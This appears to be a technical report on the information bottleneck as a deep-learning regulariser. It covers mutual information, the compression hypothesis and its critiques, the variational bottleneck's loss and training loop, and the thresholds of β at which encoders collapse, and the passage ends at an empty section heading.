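# The information bottleneck as a regulariser in deep networks: when compressing representations improves generalisation and when it does not

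## Mutual information, the bottleneck objective and the generalisation gap

The information bottleneck is a method for summarising one variable so that the summary stays informative about a second. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) introduced it in *The information bottleneck method*, with examples such as speech, where a transcript contains far less information than the sound recording but preserves the words. In deep learning, the method is used mainly as a regulariser, an extra term in a network's training objective meant to improve predictions on data outside the training set. The term limits how much information the network's internal values carry about its input. The hope is that this limit will make the network keep the information that predicts the label and discard details peculiar to the training examples.

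### Loss, overfitting and the two halves of a network

A supervised network learns from n training pairs, each an input x and its label y: a photograph and the name of the animal in it, say. A loss function scores each prediction, and lower is better. The training loss is the average score over the n pairs. What matters in use is the expected loss, the average over all the pairs that the same source of data could produce. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, define the generalisation gap as the difference between the two:

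generalisation gap = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] − (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f is the trained network and ℓ is the loss. Nobody can compute the expected loss exactly, so experimenters estimate it on a held-out test set. A network with a training loss of 0.05 and a test loss of 0.40 has an estimated gap of 0.35.

Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, describe overfitting as an excessive dependence of the trained parameters on the particular training set. Memorisation is the extreme case. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, cites a 2016 demonstration by Zhang and colleagues that classifiers can memorise random labels, which does not help them predict labels for new data. A small generalisation gap does not prove that a network is good, because a network that ignores its input and guesses has almost no gap but a high loss on both training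 and new data. A penalty that works by withholding information could therefore shrink the gap without improving predictions.

The penalty acts on a representation Z, the values at some chosen layer. Everything up to that layer is the encoder, which maps X to Z, and everything after it is the decoder, which maps Z to a prediction. Kawaguchi and colleagues point out that any network can be divided this way. An ordinary encoder always gives the same z for the same x. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) instead use a noisy encoder, which outputs a probability distribution p(z|x) for each x, and the network draws z from that distribution.

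### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable A it is H(A) = −E[log p(A)], and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely values has 3. (Natural logarithms give nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.) The conditional entropy H(A|B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains for someone who knows B. Mutual information is the reduction:

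I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

Mutual information I(A;B) is symmetric in A and B. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, also note that it is zero exactly when the variables are independent and that no one-to-one relabelling of either variable changes it. Scrambling Z reversibly therefore leaves I(Y;Z) unchanged, even if a decoder would then struggle to find the label Y in Z.

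The encoder computes Z from X without access to Y, so any information Z contains about the label must come through the input. By the data processing inequality, I(Y;Z) therefore cannot exceed I(X;Y) or I(X;Z). Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, apply the inequality layer by layer to show that later layers cannot recover information about Y that an earlier layer has lost.

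Generalisation theory also uses a different mutual information, between the training set and the trained parameters, which Simeone and Romano review. It measures how much those parameters depend on the training sample. I(X;Z), by contrast, measures how much information a trained network's representation of an input contains about that input.

### The objective, and where β goes

Tishby and colleagues started from lossy compression. There an engineer first picks a distortion function, which fixes how much each kind of error matters, and then looks for the shortest code within an error budget. For speech nobody knows the right distortion function. Their remedy was to let a second variable settle what matters. The code should carry few bits about X and many about Y, so one minimises

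I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z)

over all encoders p(z|x). In this form β multiplies the label term. At β = 0 the best code sends every input to a single point, and as β grows the code becomes finer.

The optimal code groups inputs with similar label probabilities. The probability of assigning x to a codeword z is proportional to p(z) · exp(−β D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(y|x) and p(y|z), which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Two photographs with the same label probabilities are therefore assigned to codewords with the same probabilities, however different they look. Because p(y|z) depends on the assignments it helps to determine, Tishby and colleagues solve the equations by updating each distribution in turn. They assume the joint distribution of X and Y is known and describe estimating it from a sample as "beyond the scope" of their paper, so the original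 method has no training set and therefore no generalisation gap.

In statistics, the ideal summary of X is a minimal sufficient statistic. A statistic Z is sufficient if it keeps all the information X has about Y, so that I(Y;Z) = I(X;Y), and minimal if it is also a function of every other sufficient statistic. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2023) explain in *To Compress or Not to Compress* that most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic. The bottleneck relaxes the requirement by allowing the encoder to be random and to keep only part of the label information.

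Networks come to the same objective from the prediction side. Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, the average of −log q(y|z), where q is the decoder's probability for the correct label. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, write this loss as H(Y|Z) plus a divergence that vanishes when the decoder's probabilities are exactly right. With the best possible decoder, then, the prediction loss is H(Y|Z), which equals H(Y) − I(Y;Z). The data fix H(Y), so lowering the loss means raising I(Y;Z). Adding the compression term gives the form used from here on:

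loss = prediction loss + β × I(X;Z)

A larger β means more compression, and β = 0 is ordinary training. (For a real network I(X;Z) is usually too hard to compute, and trainable versions replace it with an upper bound.)

This report puts β on the compression term, as do Alemi and colleagues, Kolchinsky and colleagues, and *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai, 2020). Many papers put it on the label term instead, including the 1999 paper, Tishby and Zaslavsky, Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, and, more recently, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026). Dividing the 1999 objective by its β shows that the two weights are reciprocals, so a weight of 100 on the label term is equivalent to 0.01 on the compression term. Readers cannot infer the convention from a method's name. For example, Fischer puts β on the label term even when writing out the objective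 of Alemi and colleagues, who had put it on the compression term.

### Splitting the penalty in two

The penalty falls on everything Z reveals about X, including the part that predicts the label. To separate the parts, expand the information that Z carries about the pair (X, Y) in two orders, using the chain rule for mutual information:

I(X,Y;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y)

I(X,Y;Z) = I(X;Z) + I(Y;Z|X)

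The last term, I(Y;Z|X), is zero, because the encoder works from X alone and so Z has nothing to add about Y for someone who already knows X. Equating the two lines gives

I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y)

*Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (Federici, Dutta and colleagues, 2020) calls I(Y;Z) the predictive information and I(X;Z|Y) the superfluous information. If X is a photograph of a dog and Y is the label "dog", the superfluous information would include whatever Z records about the lighting, the background and the angle of the head that the label does not already imply.

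A representation that predicts the label at all must have positive I(X;Z), but its superfluous information, I(X;Z|Y), can in principle be zero. All sufficient representations have the same I(Y;Z), so among them minimising I(X;Z) is equivalent to minimising I(X;Z|Y). The two objectives differ once the penalty is large enough that the representation loses label information as well.

### The information plane

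The information plane shows each encoder as a point, with I(X;Z) on the horizontal axis and I(Y;Z) on the vertical axis. By the data processing inequality, I(Y;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Z) or I(X;Y). The curve of best trade-offs shows the largest I(Y;Z) achievable at each value of I(X;Z). Each layer of a network is also a point on the plane, and deeper layers have no more I(X;Z) or I(Y;Z) than the layers before them.

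Encoders with equal loss lie on a straight line of slope β. Minimising the loss moves that line up and to the left until it just touches the curve, at a point where the curve's slope is also β. If the curve bends smoothly, each slope occurs at one point, and varying β traces the whole trade-off.

Noisy labels produce such a bend. Suppose X is a fair bit, Y is X with a 10% chance of a flip, and the encoder passes on X with flip probability q. By the formulas that Zaidi and colleagues give for this case, a perfect copy of X carries 1 bit about X and 0.53 bits about the label, while a copy with q = 0.11 carries about 0.5 bits about X and 0.30 bits about the label. The first half-bit about X therefore adds more label information than the second. The slope falls from 0.64 at the origin to zero at the perfect copy, and each β between those values gives a different q.

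Kolchinsky and colleagues prove that when the input fully determines the label, the curve instead rises along the diagonal until I(X;Z) reaches H(Y), then stays flat. They argue that most real classification data are of this kind, if only because each input usually appears once, with one label.

### An example with eight values

Let X be a three-bit string, with all eight values equally likely, and let Y be its first bit. Then H(X) is 3 bits and H(Y) is 1 bit. Suppose each of four encoders has the best possible decoder, so that the prediction loss is H(Y|Z).

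| What Z keeps | I(X;Z) | I(Y;Z) | Superfluous bits | Prediction loss | Total loss | At β = 0.5 | At β = 1 | At β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three bits | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3β | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| The first bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | β | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| The first bit, with an 11% chance of a flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5β | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

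In the third row, a bit has an 11% chance of being flipped, so its conditional entropy is almost exactly half a bit. This reduces the information Z carries about X by half a bit and leaves half a bit of uncertainty about Y.

For any β between 0 and 1 the one-bit encoder has the lowest loss of the four. Above 1, keeping nothing wins. No cleverer encoder changes this. Substituting the split into the loss gives, for every possible encoder,

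loss = 1 − (1 − β) I(Y;Z) + β I(X;Z|Y)

With β between 0 and 1, the loss is smallest when I(Y;Z) is at its maximum of 1 bit and the superfluous information is zero. The one-bit encoder meets both conditions and has a loss of β. With β above 1, both terms after the 1 can only add to the loss, so the loss is smallest for an encoder that keeps nothing, which makes both terms zero. At exactly β = 1, the label term drops out and the loss is 1 + I(X;Z|Y), so every encoder with no superfluous information has the same loss of 1. The last three rows of the table are examples, and any flip probability between 0 and 50% would also work.

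On the information plane, the three tied encoders lie on the diagonal part of the curve, which has slope 1. The encoder that keeps all three bits lies on the flat part and ties with the one-bit encoder only at β = 0. *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (2019) restates the general result for any label that is a function of the input. The solutions on the diagonal tie at β = 1, those on the flat part tie at β = 0, and the corner where the two parts meet is optimal for every β in between.

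The example has no training set, because the whole distribution is known. Suppose a network trains on only four of the eight values: 000 and 010, with label 0, and 101 and 111, with label 1. The third bit now matches the label on every training pair. If an encoder keeps all three bits, the decoder can use the third alone, which gives no errors in training but errors on half of all eight values. Keeping only the first bit prevents this. But an encoder that keeps only the third bit has the same training loss and the same penalty, β, and still leads to errors on that half of the values.

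### Three views of the penalty

Researchers disagree about what limiting I(X;Z) does for a network that learns from a sample. Tishby and Zaslavsky hold that it explains why deep networks generalise at all: "Compression is thus necessary for generalization." Alemi and colleagues make the more modest claim that the penalty is "a decent regularizer in and of itself", which could be true even if ordinary networks never compress. Sceptics think mutual information is the wrong thing to penalise. They can point to ties like the one at β = 1, which prevent β from controlling the amount of compression, and to the observation, reviewed by Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, that in many networks without noise I(X;Z) is either constant or infinite regardless of the weights. The dispute continues. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) notes that networks can generalise well without clear compression and can compress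 yet generalise poorly, *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) found that the effect of compression varies with architecture and dataset, and *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026) treats the link between low mutual information and tight clustering of representations as debated. The views differ on whether a low I(X;Z) guarantees a small generalisation gap, whether networks compress during ordinary training, whether such compression can be measured, and whether more compressed representations give better test accuracy. Two practical questions are whether the penalty helps when fine-tuning large pretrained models, and whether the information it discards turns out to be needed when the data or the task changes.

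## The view that compression is why deep networks generalise

Classical learning theory predicts that a model with very many parameters will overfit, yet deep networks often have a small generalisation gap. Shwartz-Ziv (2022), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, offers the information bottleneck as an explanation. Naftali Tishby, who supervised that thesis, told Quanta Magazine that "the most important part of learning is actually forgetting" (*New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning*, 2017). On this view, a network first fits its examples and then discards details of the input that are irrelevant to the label, and this compression makes it work on new data. The case for this view rests on a theoretical argument from 2015 and an experiment from 2017.

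### The 2015 argument: fewer values need fewer examples

By the data processing inequality, a layer can lose information about X but never gain any. Tishby and Zaslavsky argue that some loss is needed, and their reason is statistical. Suppose Z can take K distinct values, and a learner has to work out from n examples how each value goes with the labels. If K is small, every value turns up often. If K is large, many values turn up once or never, and the learner is guessing. Tishby and Zaslavsky borrow a 2010 theorem by Shamir, Sabato and Tishby that limits the error in estimating the label information from a sample:

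error in I(Y;Z) = O(K · |Y| / √n)

where |Y| is the number of possible labels. The number of possible inputs does not appear, so the input can be as rich as one likes provided that Z is coarse.

Counting the possible values of a layer of real-valued units isn't useful, so Tishby and Zaslavsky use an effective count, K ≈ 2^I(X;Z), which halves with each bit of compression. With n = 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants and the number of labels, the error bound K/√n is about 10 for a representation with 10 bits of information about X, which guarantees nothing, and 0.08 for one with 3 bits. Because the bound shrinks with the square root of n, removing one bit improves it as much as quadrupling the training set. The raw input contains at least as much information about the label as any layer, but it is too complex to learn from with any guarantee. Tishby and Zaslavsky therefore conclude that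 compression is necessary.

The theorem gives an upper limit on the error, and the error may be small even when that limit is large, so the theorem does not show that compression is necessary for generalisation. At most, it shows that compression is one way to keep the error small, and only under certain conditions. Shwartz-Ziv warns that a real network also learns its encoder from the training examples, which can itself cause overfitting.

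K also doesn't measure which inputs share a value. An encoder that groups half the dogs with half the cats can be as compact as one that separates dogs from cats. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, concede a related point. (Schwartz-Ziv is the Shwartz-Ziv of the thesis, spelled differently.) When the label is a fixed function of the input, mutual information alone cannot distinguish a simple rule from an essentially random one, because shuffling the inputs doesn't change the mutual information. They propose softening the rule so that inputs near the boundary between two labels have label probabilities between 0 and 1, and they built their experimental task this way.

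### The 2017 experiment

Each input in the task is a string of 12 bits, one for each of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, so there are 4,096 equally likely patterns. The label is 0 or 1 and is set by comparing a function of the pattern with a threshold. The function does not change when the sphere rotates, and the threshold is slightly softened, so that I(X;Y) is about 0.99 bits. Patterns that are rotations of one another form 64 families, and knowing a pattern's family is enough to predict its label as well as possible. An ideal representation therefore needs to keep at most 6 of the input's 12 bits of information.

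The task suits the 2015 argument well. Suppose a learner is trained on 5% of the patterns, about 205. If it treats every pattern as unrelated to the others, it can't use them to predict the remaining 3,891. If it has somehow learned to distinguish only between families, it has on average three examples of each.

The networks were tiny. In the main runs they had 12 inputs, hidden layers of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units, and a single output, with 282 connections in all. The hidden units used the tanh function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained the networks on the cross-entropy loss by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each weight update from a small batch of examples, and added no explicit regulariser. They repeated each run with 50 different sets of starting weights and training samples.

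To estimate mutual information, they divided the range of each unit's output into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each of the 4,096 patterns fell into. Since they knew the full distribution, they could calculate the probabilities of the binned outputs exactly instead of estimating them from a sample. Their I(Y;Z) therefore covers all the patterns, including those outside the training set, and serves as a measure of test performance. However, the measured I(X;Z) depends on the width of the bins, because two patterns that produce slightly different outputs count as the same if they share a bin.

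With 85% of the patterns for training, I(Y;Z) rose in the first few hundred epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set). Then the paths on the information plane turned left. For most of the remaining 10,000 epochs I(X;Z) fell, while I(Y;Z) mostly went on rising. This is surprising, as *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) points out, because the loss has no compression term. The 50 networks followed much the same route and finished close to the curve of best trade-offs. Each layer's encoder roughly satisfied the bottleneck equations for some β, and deeper layers matched larger values. (The paper puts β on the label term, so its own values fall with depth.)

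Extra layers also sped up learning. A network with one hidden layer had not reached a good I(Y;Z) after 10,000 epochs, but one with six had all the relevant information at its output within 400. To explain this, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby suppose that compression happens as the weights wander randomly, and that it takes time exponential in the amount compressed. Several small compressions are then much quicker than one large one. With the constants set to 1, compressing by 6 units at once takes about e⁶ ≈ 403 steps, while three compressions of 2 units each take 3e² ≈ 22 steps in total.

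Even in the founding experiment, compression did not always help. In the runs on 5% of the patterns, the fitting phase looked the same as in the other runs, but the layers lost a good deal of label information during the compression phase. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby call this overfitting and attribute it largely to the compression itself, which "simplifies the layers' representations but also loses relevant information".

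### Three claims that can fail separately

In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues divide the theory into three claims: training has a fitting phase and then a compression phase, the compression causes good generalisation, and noise in the gradients causes the compression. They dispute that any of these holds in general. Different evidence bears on each claim. For instance, a network that discarded irrelevant detail while it was still fitting would have no separate compression phase, but discarding that detail might still be what made it generalise. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* similarly argues that the early counter-evidence refutes only a universal, explicit compression phase at the end of training.

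The claim that training has two phases is empirical, and anyone with a trustworthy measure of I(X;Z) can check it on other networks. The 2017 paper found the same paths with a second, non-symmetric rule. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it examined only the gradients. Quanta Magazine reported a follow-up on MNIST with networks of 330,000 connections, in which the two phases appeared again with a sharper transition. Tishby said he was "completely convinced" that the phenomenon was general.

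Later results are less uniform. In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) repeated the small-network experiment with five activation functions and saw the standard I(X;Z) fall only with tanh. They then replaced I(X;Z) with a quantity based on synergy, the information that input features give together but not individually, and it fell with all five. This preserves a compression phase but departs from the original theory, because the 2015 argument and the usual penalty both concern I(X;Z).

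**Gradient noise causes the compression.** Early in training, different batches push the weights in similar directions, so the average gradient is large compared with its variation between batches. Once the training error is small, the batches mostly push in different directions, and the weights drift almost at random. In the 2017 runs, this switch came at around epoch 350, about when compression began. Quanta Magazine gives the example of dog photographs, only some of which have a house in the background. Some batches strengthen the network's link between dogs and houses and others weaken it, until the link disappears.

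In the formal version of the argument, random drift spreads the weights as widely as possible while keeping the training error low. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argue that this maximises the remaining uncertainty about the input, H(X|Z). The data fix H(X), so I(X;Z) must fall. The doubtful step is from widely spread weights to uncertainty about the input, and the 2017 paper leaves the rigorous analysis of that step to later work.

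Shwartz-Ziv later tested the timing by changing the batch size. This moved the switch in the gradients, and the start of compression moved with it, roughly linearly. That is better evidence than a single coincidence, but both events could follow from the training error levelling off. Saxe and colleagues ran a sharper test by computing each gradient on the whole training set, which removes the noise, and they report that compression still occurred.

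The claim that compression causes generalisation is the one that matters most for regularisation and the one that the 2017 experiment supports least. The evidence is that I(Y;Z) rose while I(X;Z) fell. No run prevented compression while holding everything else fixed, and in the runs on 5% of the patterns, both quantities fell together. The paper is fairly careful about this claim. Its authors "believe" that compression is largely responsible for the absence of overfitting, and they say that it can explain the success of deep learning if the findings hold for general networks and tasks.

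### A revival in large language models

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious recent defence of the view. It follows OLMo2, a family of language models whose developers publish checkpoints from the course of training. Here X is the text up to a given point and Y is the text that follows, though the main estimates use only single tokens (words or pieces of words). In the 7-billion-parameter model, I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z) both rose at first. About when the loss levelled off, I(X;Z) began to fall while I(Y;Z) held roughly steady. The 32-billion-parameter model also showed two phases. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase, but then oscillated and moved slowly away from the bound.

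Conklin and colleagues also compared information measures for 47 finished models with the models' average scores on six benchmarks. The ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z), their measure of how close a model is to optimal compression, had a correlation of 0.52 with the scores. For I(X;Z) alone the correlation was −0.38, and for I(Y;Z) alone it was 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

This extends the two-phase pattern well beyond toy networks, although with a different measure. The estimator uses only the direction of each representation, averages over all layers, and is better for comparing models than for finding true values in bits. When the estimates included longer stretches of text, I(Y;Z) also fell in the second phase. The study's evidence on causation is weaker because the 47 models also differ in their data and training recipes, either of which could drive both the ratio and the scores.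 Conklin and colleagues suggest modest applications, such as using the ratio to decide when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep, neither of which involves adding a penalty.

### From explanation to penalty

In 2015 it was fairly natural to infer that if compression makes networks generalise, more of it should make them generalise better. Tishby and Zaslavsky saw "no reason to believe" that existing training methods would reach the best point for a given sample size. They defined a "complexity gap", the unnecessary information about X that a network's output still carries, and called for new algorithms to push layers towards the optimum. A penalty on I(X;Z) is an obvious way to try this.

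The 2017 results undercut this motive, because if trained layers already lie on or near the bound, a penalty has little left to remove. In the abstract of a 2017 talk, Tishby wrote that stochastic gradient descent "actually achieves this optimal bound". He also called deep networks "provably optimal universal learning machines" in the abstract of *The Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Neural Networks*. Someone who believes this should expect a penalty to add almost nothing to accuracy. Accordingly, the practical suggestions in the 2017 paper are mainly about speed, such as replacing gradient descent in the long second phase with a simpler random search.

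The case for a compression penalty assumes that compression causes generalisation, that ordinary training compresses too little, and that the penalty removes the right information. The runs on 5% of the patterns cast doubt on the third assumption. By the 2015 argument, compression should help most when samples are small, but in those runs it destroyed label information. An explicit penalty may do better because the prediction loss directly opposes it, but that loss is also computed only on the training sample. A penalty with a fixed β also acts from the first step, while the network is still fitting the data, whereas in the theory compression comes after fitting.

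A compression penalty could improve generalisation even if compression does not explain why ordinary networks generalise. If those networks do not compress, they have more irrelevant information for the penalty to remove. Alex Alemi, who had helped to develop a trainable version of the objective, distinguished the two uses in an interview with Quanta Magazine, describing the bottleneck as both a theoretical tool and "a tool for constructing new objectives".

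It is still common to credit compression for generalisation. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* studies networks that predict through a layer of human-readable concepts, such as the features of a bird. It links generalisation to a pattern of memorisation followed by compression, and adds a regulariser meant to enforce that pattern in the concept layer. On a dataset of bird photographs, both versions of the regulariser raised the accuracy of all seven models tested, by 0.4 to 4.7 percentage points. On a dataset of animals, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 0.3. The gains on birds suggest that the models trained without the regulariser kept information they would have done better to discard, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary training already compresses as much as it should.

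## The view that the penalty is a practical regulariser: training with a variational bottleneck

Whatever explains why ordinary networks generalise, an engineer can treat the compression penalty as one regulariser among many and test it by training the same network at several values of β and comparing the errors on held-out data. The penalty is worth using if some β above zero gives the lowest error.

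Before 2016, this comparison was not feasible for most deep networks. The original method uses a table of probabilities with an entry for every input, which is unworkable for photographs, and the other solvable case requires X, Y and Z to be jointly Gaussian. Alemi and colleagues made the comparison feasible with the variational information bottleneck (VIB), which replaces both mutual informations with bounds that a network can compute from samples. "Variational" means that a simpler distribution, which the designer chooses or the network learns, replaces one that nobody can calculate.

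### Two bounds and a loss

Both I(Y;Z) and I(X;Z) involve an average over every possible input. For I(Y;Z) the difficult part is p(y|z), the true probability of each label given the representation. VIB uses the decoder's own probability q(y|z) instead. Because a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is never negative, the substitution can only lower the result:

I(Y;Z) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|z)]

The expectation on the right is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, so ordinary classifier training already raises this lower bound.

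For I(X;Z) the difficult part is p(z), the distribution of representations over all inputs together. The encoder supplies p(z|x) for any single x, but p(z) mixes these distributions across the whole population. VIB substitutes a distribution r(z), called the prior, which in the original version is a standard normal in every dimension. The average divergence of the encoder's output from this prior is

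E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))] = I(X;Z) + KL(p(z) ‖ r(z))

The last term cannot be negative, so the left side is an upper bound on I(X;Z). Putting the two bounds together and averaging over the n training pairs gives the VIB loss:

loss = (1/n) Σᵢ { E[−log q(yᵢ|z)] + β KL(p(z|xᵢ) ‖ r(z)) }

where z is a draw from p(z|xᵢ). Apart from the constant H(Y), this is an upper bound on the bottleneck loss for the training data. Its first term is the usual cross-entropy on a noisy representation, and its second is the regulariser.

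### The training loop

In the standard version the encoder outputs two lists of K numbers for each input, a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every dimension of Z. The network then has to draw z at random, which is a problem for gradient descent, because a random draw has no derivative with respect to μ or σ. The reparameterisation trick gets round this. The program draws ε from a standard normal and sets

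z = μ(x) + σ(x) · ε

The randomness now comes from outside the network, and z is a differentiable function of μ and σ. One training step runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of training pairs.
2. Run the encoder on each x to get μ(x) and σ(x).
3. Draw a fresh ε for each x and compute z.
4. Run the decoder on z and compute the cross-entropy with the true label.
5. Compute the penalty, ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), summing over the K dimensions.
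6. Add β times the penalty to the cross-entropy and average over the batch.
7. Update the encoder and decoder by gradient descent on this average.

A single draw of z per input gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. The penalty adds little computation because it has a closed form. The designer picks both K and β, and the two interact. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2021) tune both in *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, because a smaller K also compresses.

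### What one dimension costs

With a standard normal prior, the formula in step 5 gives these penalties for a single dimension.

| Mean | Standard deviation | Penalty in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 4.50 |

A dimension that ignores the input can match the prior exactly, which makes its penalty zero. Moving the mean away from zero adds half the mean's square to the penalty. Reducing the noise adds little at first, but the penalty grows without limit as σ approaches zero, by about 0.69 nats (one bit) for each further halving, so an encoder with no noise would have an infinite penalty.

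β scales these penalties. At β = 0.001, a dimension with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 adds 0.0023 to the loss. At β = 1 it adds 2.32, about as much as the cross-entropy of a blind guess among ten classes. The cross-entropy term favours less noise, since noise makes the label harder to predict. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* describes how the two terms balance at some positive noise level for every input. This level can vary across inputs and dimensions, so the network learns how much information to keep in each dimension for each input.

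The penalty can be much larger than the mutual information it bounds. If an encoder gives every input the same distribution, with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, Z carries no information about X, yet the penalty is 2.32 nats, all of it slack in the bound. If the encoder instead gives two equally common classes means of 2 and −2, both with standard deviation 0.5, the two distributions hardly overlap, so I(X;Z) is about 0.69 nats, but the penalty is again 2.32. Training would reduce the slack by moving the means inwards. At 1 and −1 the penalty falls to 0.82 nats, though the distributions overlap a little more.

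A low penalty therefore guarantees a low I(X;Z), but a high penalty doesn't show that I(X;Z) is high. The penalty also depends on the scale of Z, since multiplying Z by ten increases the penalty without changing the mutual information. So VIB regularises the position and spread of the representations as well as their information content.

### Turning up β

Increasing the penalty weight β cannot lower the optimal solution's prediction loss on the training set, and may raise it. A larger β therefore improves performance on new data only if it reduces the generalisation gap by more than it raises the training loss.

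Alemi and colleagues measured the trade-off on MNIST with a 256-dimensional bottleneck. At very small β, the encoder reduced its noise almost to zero, the network behaved much like an ordinary one, and the test error was higher than the training error. The best results came with β between 0.001 and 0.01, where the upper bound on I(X;Z) was between 10 and 100 bits. Above about 0.01, the error rose sharply on both training and test data. They report that Z then carried less than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart.

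A second version uses a two-dimensional bottleneck, so each test image can be plotted as an ellipse covering the likely values of z. The ellipses grow as β rises. At β = 0.1, ellipses for the same digit overlap so much that nobody could tell which image produced a given z, but different digits are still mostly distinct. As β increases further, the classes overlap too, and past a critical value the encoder collapses and loses essentially all the label information.

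Alemi and colleagues also noticed a possible way to choose β. Averaging the decoder's predictions over 12 draws of z helped at intermediate values of β, and test results were best roughly where that benefit disappeared. In principle, one could look for this point using only the training set. They did not study the idea further, and β is still usually chosen using held-out data.

The penalty can also stop a network from memorising. Fischer assigned fixed random labels to the images in Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. Ordinary networks began to memorise the labels after about 40 epochs, but networks with a bottleneck learned nothing in 100 epochs when β was about 0.007 or more (after conversion to the convention used here). A regulariser should do this, but the bottleneck objective doesn't fully explain it. Each image in the training set has exactly one label, so an encoder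 that memorised the labels and passed on nothing else would carry only 3.3 bits, none of them superfluous. For any β below 1, it would have a lower loss than an encoder that ignored the input. The networks didn't find this solution, presumably because the noise makes such an arbitrary rule hard to learn by gradient descent. That would make the result more an effect of training than a property of the optimum.

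### When the encoder ignores the input

Collapse has an exact theory. An encoder that ignores the input has a loss of H(Y). Any other encoder, with the best possible decoder, has a loss of H(Y) − I(Y;Z) + β I(X;Z). The second is lower only if

I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z) > β

So learning is worthwhile only when β is below the largest value this ratio can take for the dataset. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, call a dataset learnable at a given β if some encoder beats the one that ignores its input. (They put β on the label term, so the thresholds below are the reciprocals of theirs.) The threshold is 1 if the input fully determines the label, as in the earlier example with eight values, and lower if the labels are noisy.

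To find the threshold for a noisy dataset, Wu and colleagues start from the collapsed encoder and ask whether a small change could reduce the loss. To first order no change has any effect, so they look at the second-order effect. It is enough to consider an encoder that very faintly signals whether the input belongs to some group Ω. Learning is possible whenever, for some group,

β < ( Σ_y p(y|Ω)² / p(y) − 1 ) / ( 1/p(Ω) − 1 )

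The right side is large when Ω is a big group of inputs whose labels are predictable and uncommon among other inputs. If two digits are equally common, 20% of the labels are flipped, and Ω is all the images of one digit, then p(Ω) is 0.5, the numerator is (0.64 + 0.04)/0.5 − 1 = 0.36, the denominator is 1, and the threshold is 0.36. With 10% of the labels flipped, the threshold is 0.64, which is the slope at the origin of the information curve for a fair bit with that much noise.

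The experiments roughly matched this prediction. On MNIST zeros and ones with 20% label noise, VIB networks performed at chance until β fell below about 0.31, and then accuracy rose abruptly. On a noisy version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the predicted and observed thresholds were both about 0.95. With very noisy labels the threshold can be as low as 0.002, so a β that works well on clean data could prevent any learning.

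Network size matters too. Wu and colleagues found that networks with 128 hidden units per layer collapsed at a lower β than networks with 512. If a network is too small to separate two classes, the effect is the same as if the classes overlapped in the data. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, also saw networks collapse on CIFAR-10 with clean labels. Of 25 networks that differed only in the strength of the bottleneck, the eight most compressed (β of 0.32 and above) ended at chance accuracy, while the others (β of 0.27 and below) trained successfully. A larger network of Fischer's trained successfully at a β of 0.5.

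The theory gives an upper limit for β but little guidance on the best value. Wu and colleagues suggest first estimating the limit, by training an ordinary classifier and searching its predictions for the group with the highest threshold, and then searching for β only below it. Even this limit can be far higher than the values that work in practice. The MNIST labels are clean, so the exact objective would keep all the label information until β reached 1, yet Alemi's 256-dimensional network failed at around 0.01. The cause must be the approximation or the training. Fischer's VIB networks for Fashion MNIST, with four dimensions and a learned prior, could still classify at β = 0.5, though less accurately than at smaller values.

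### The first results

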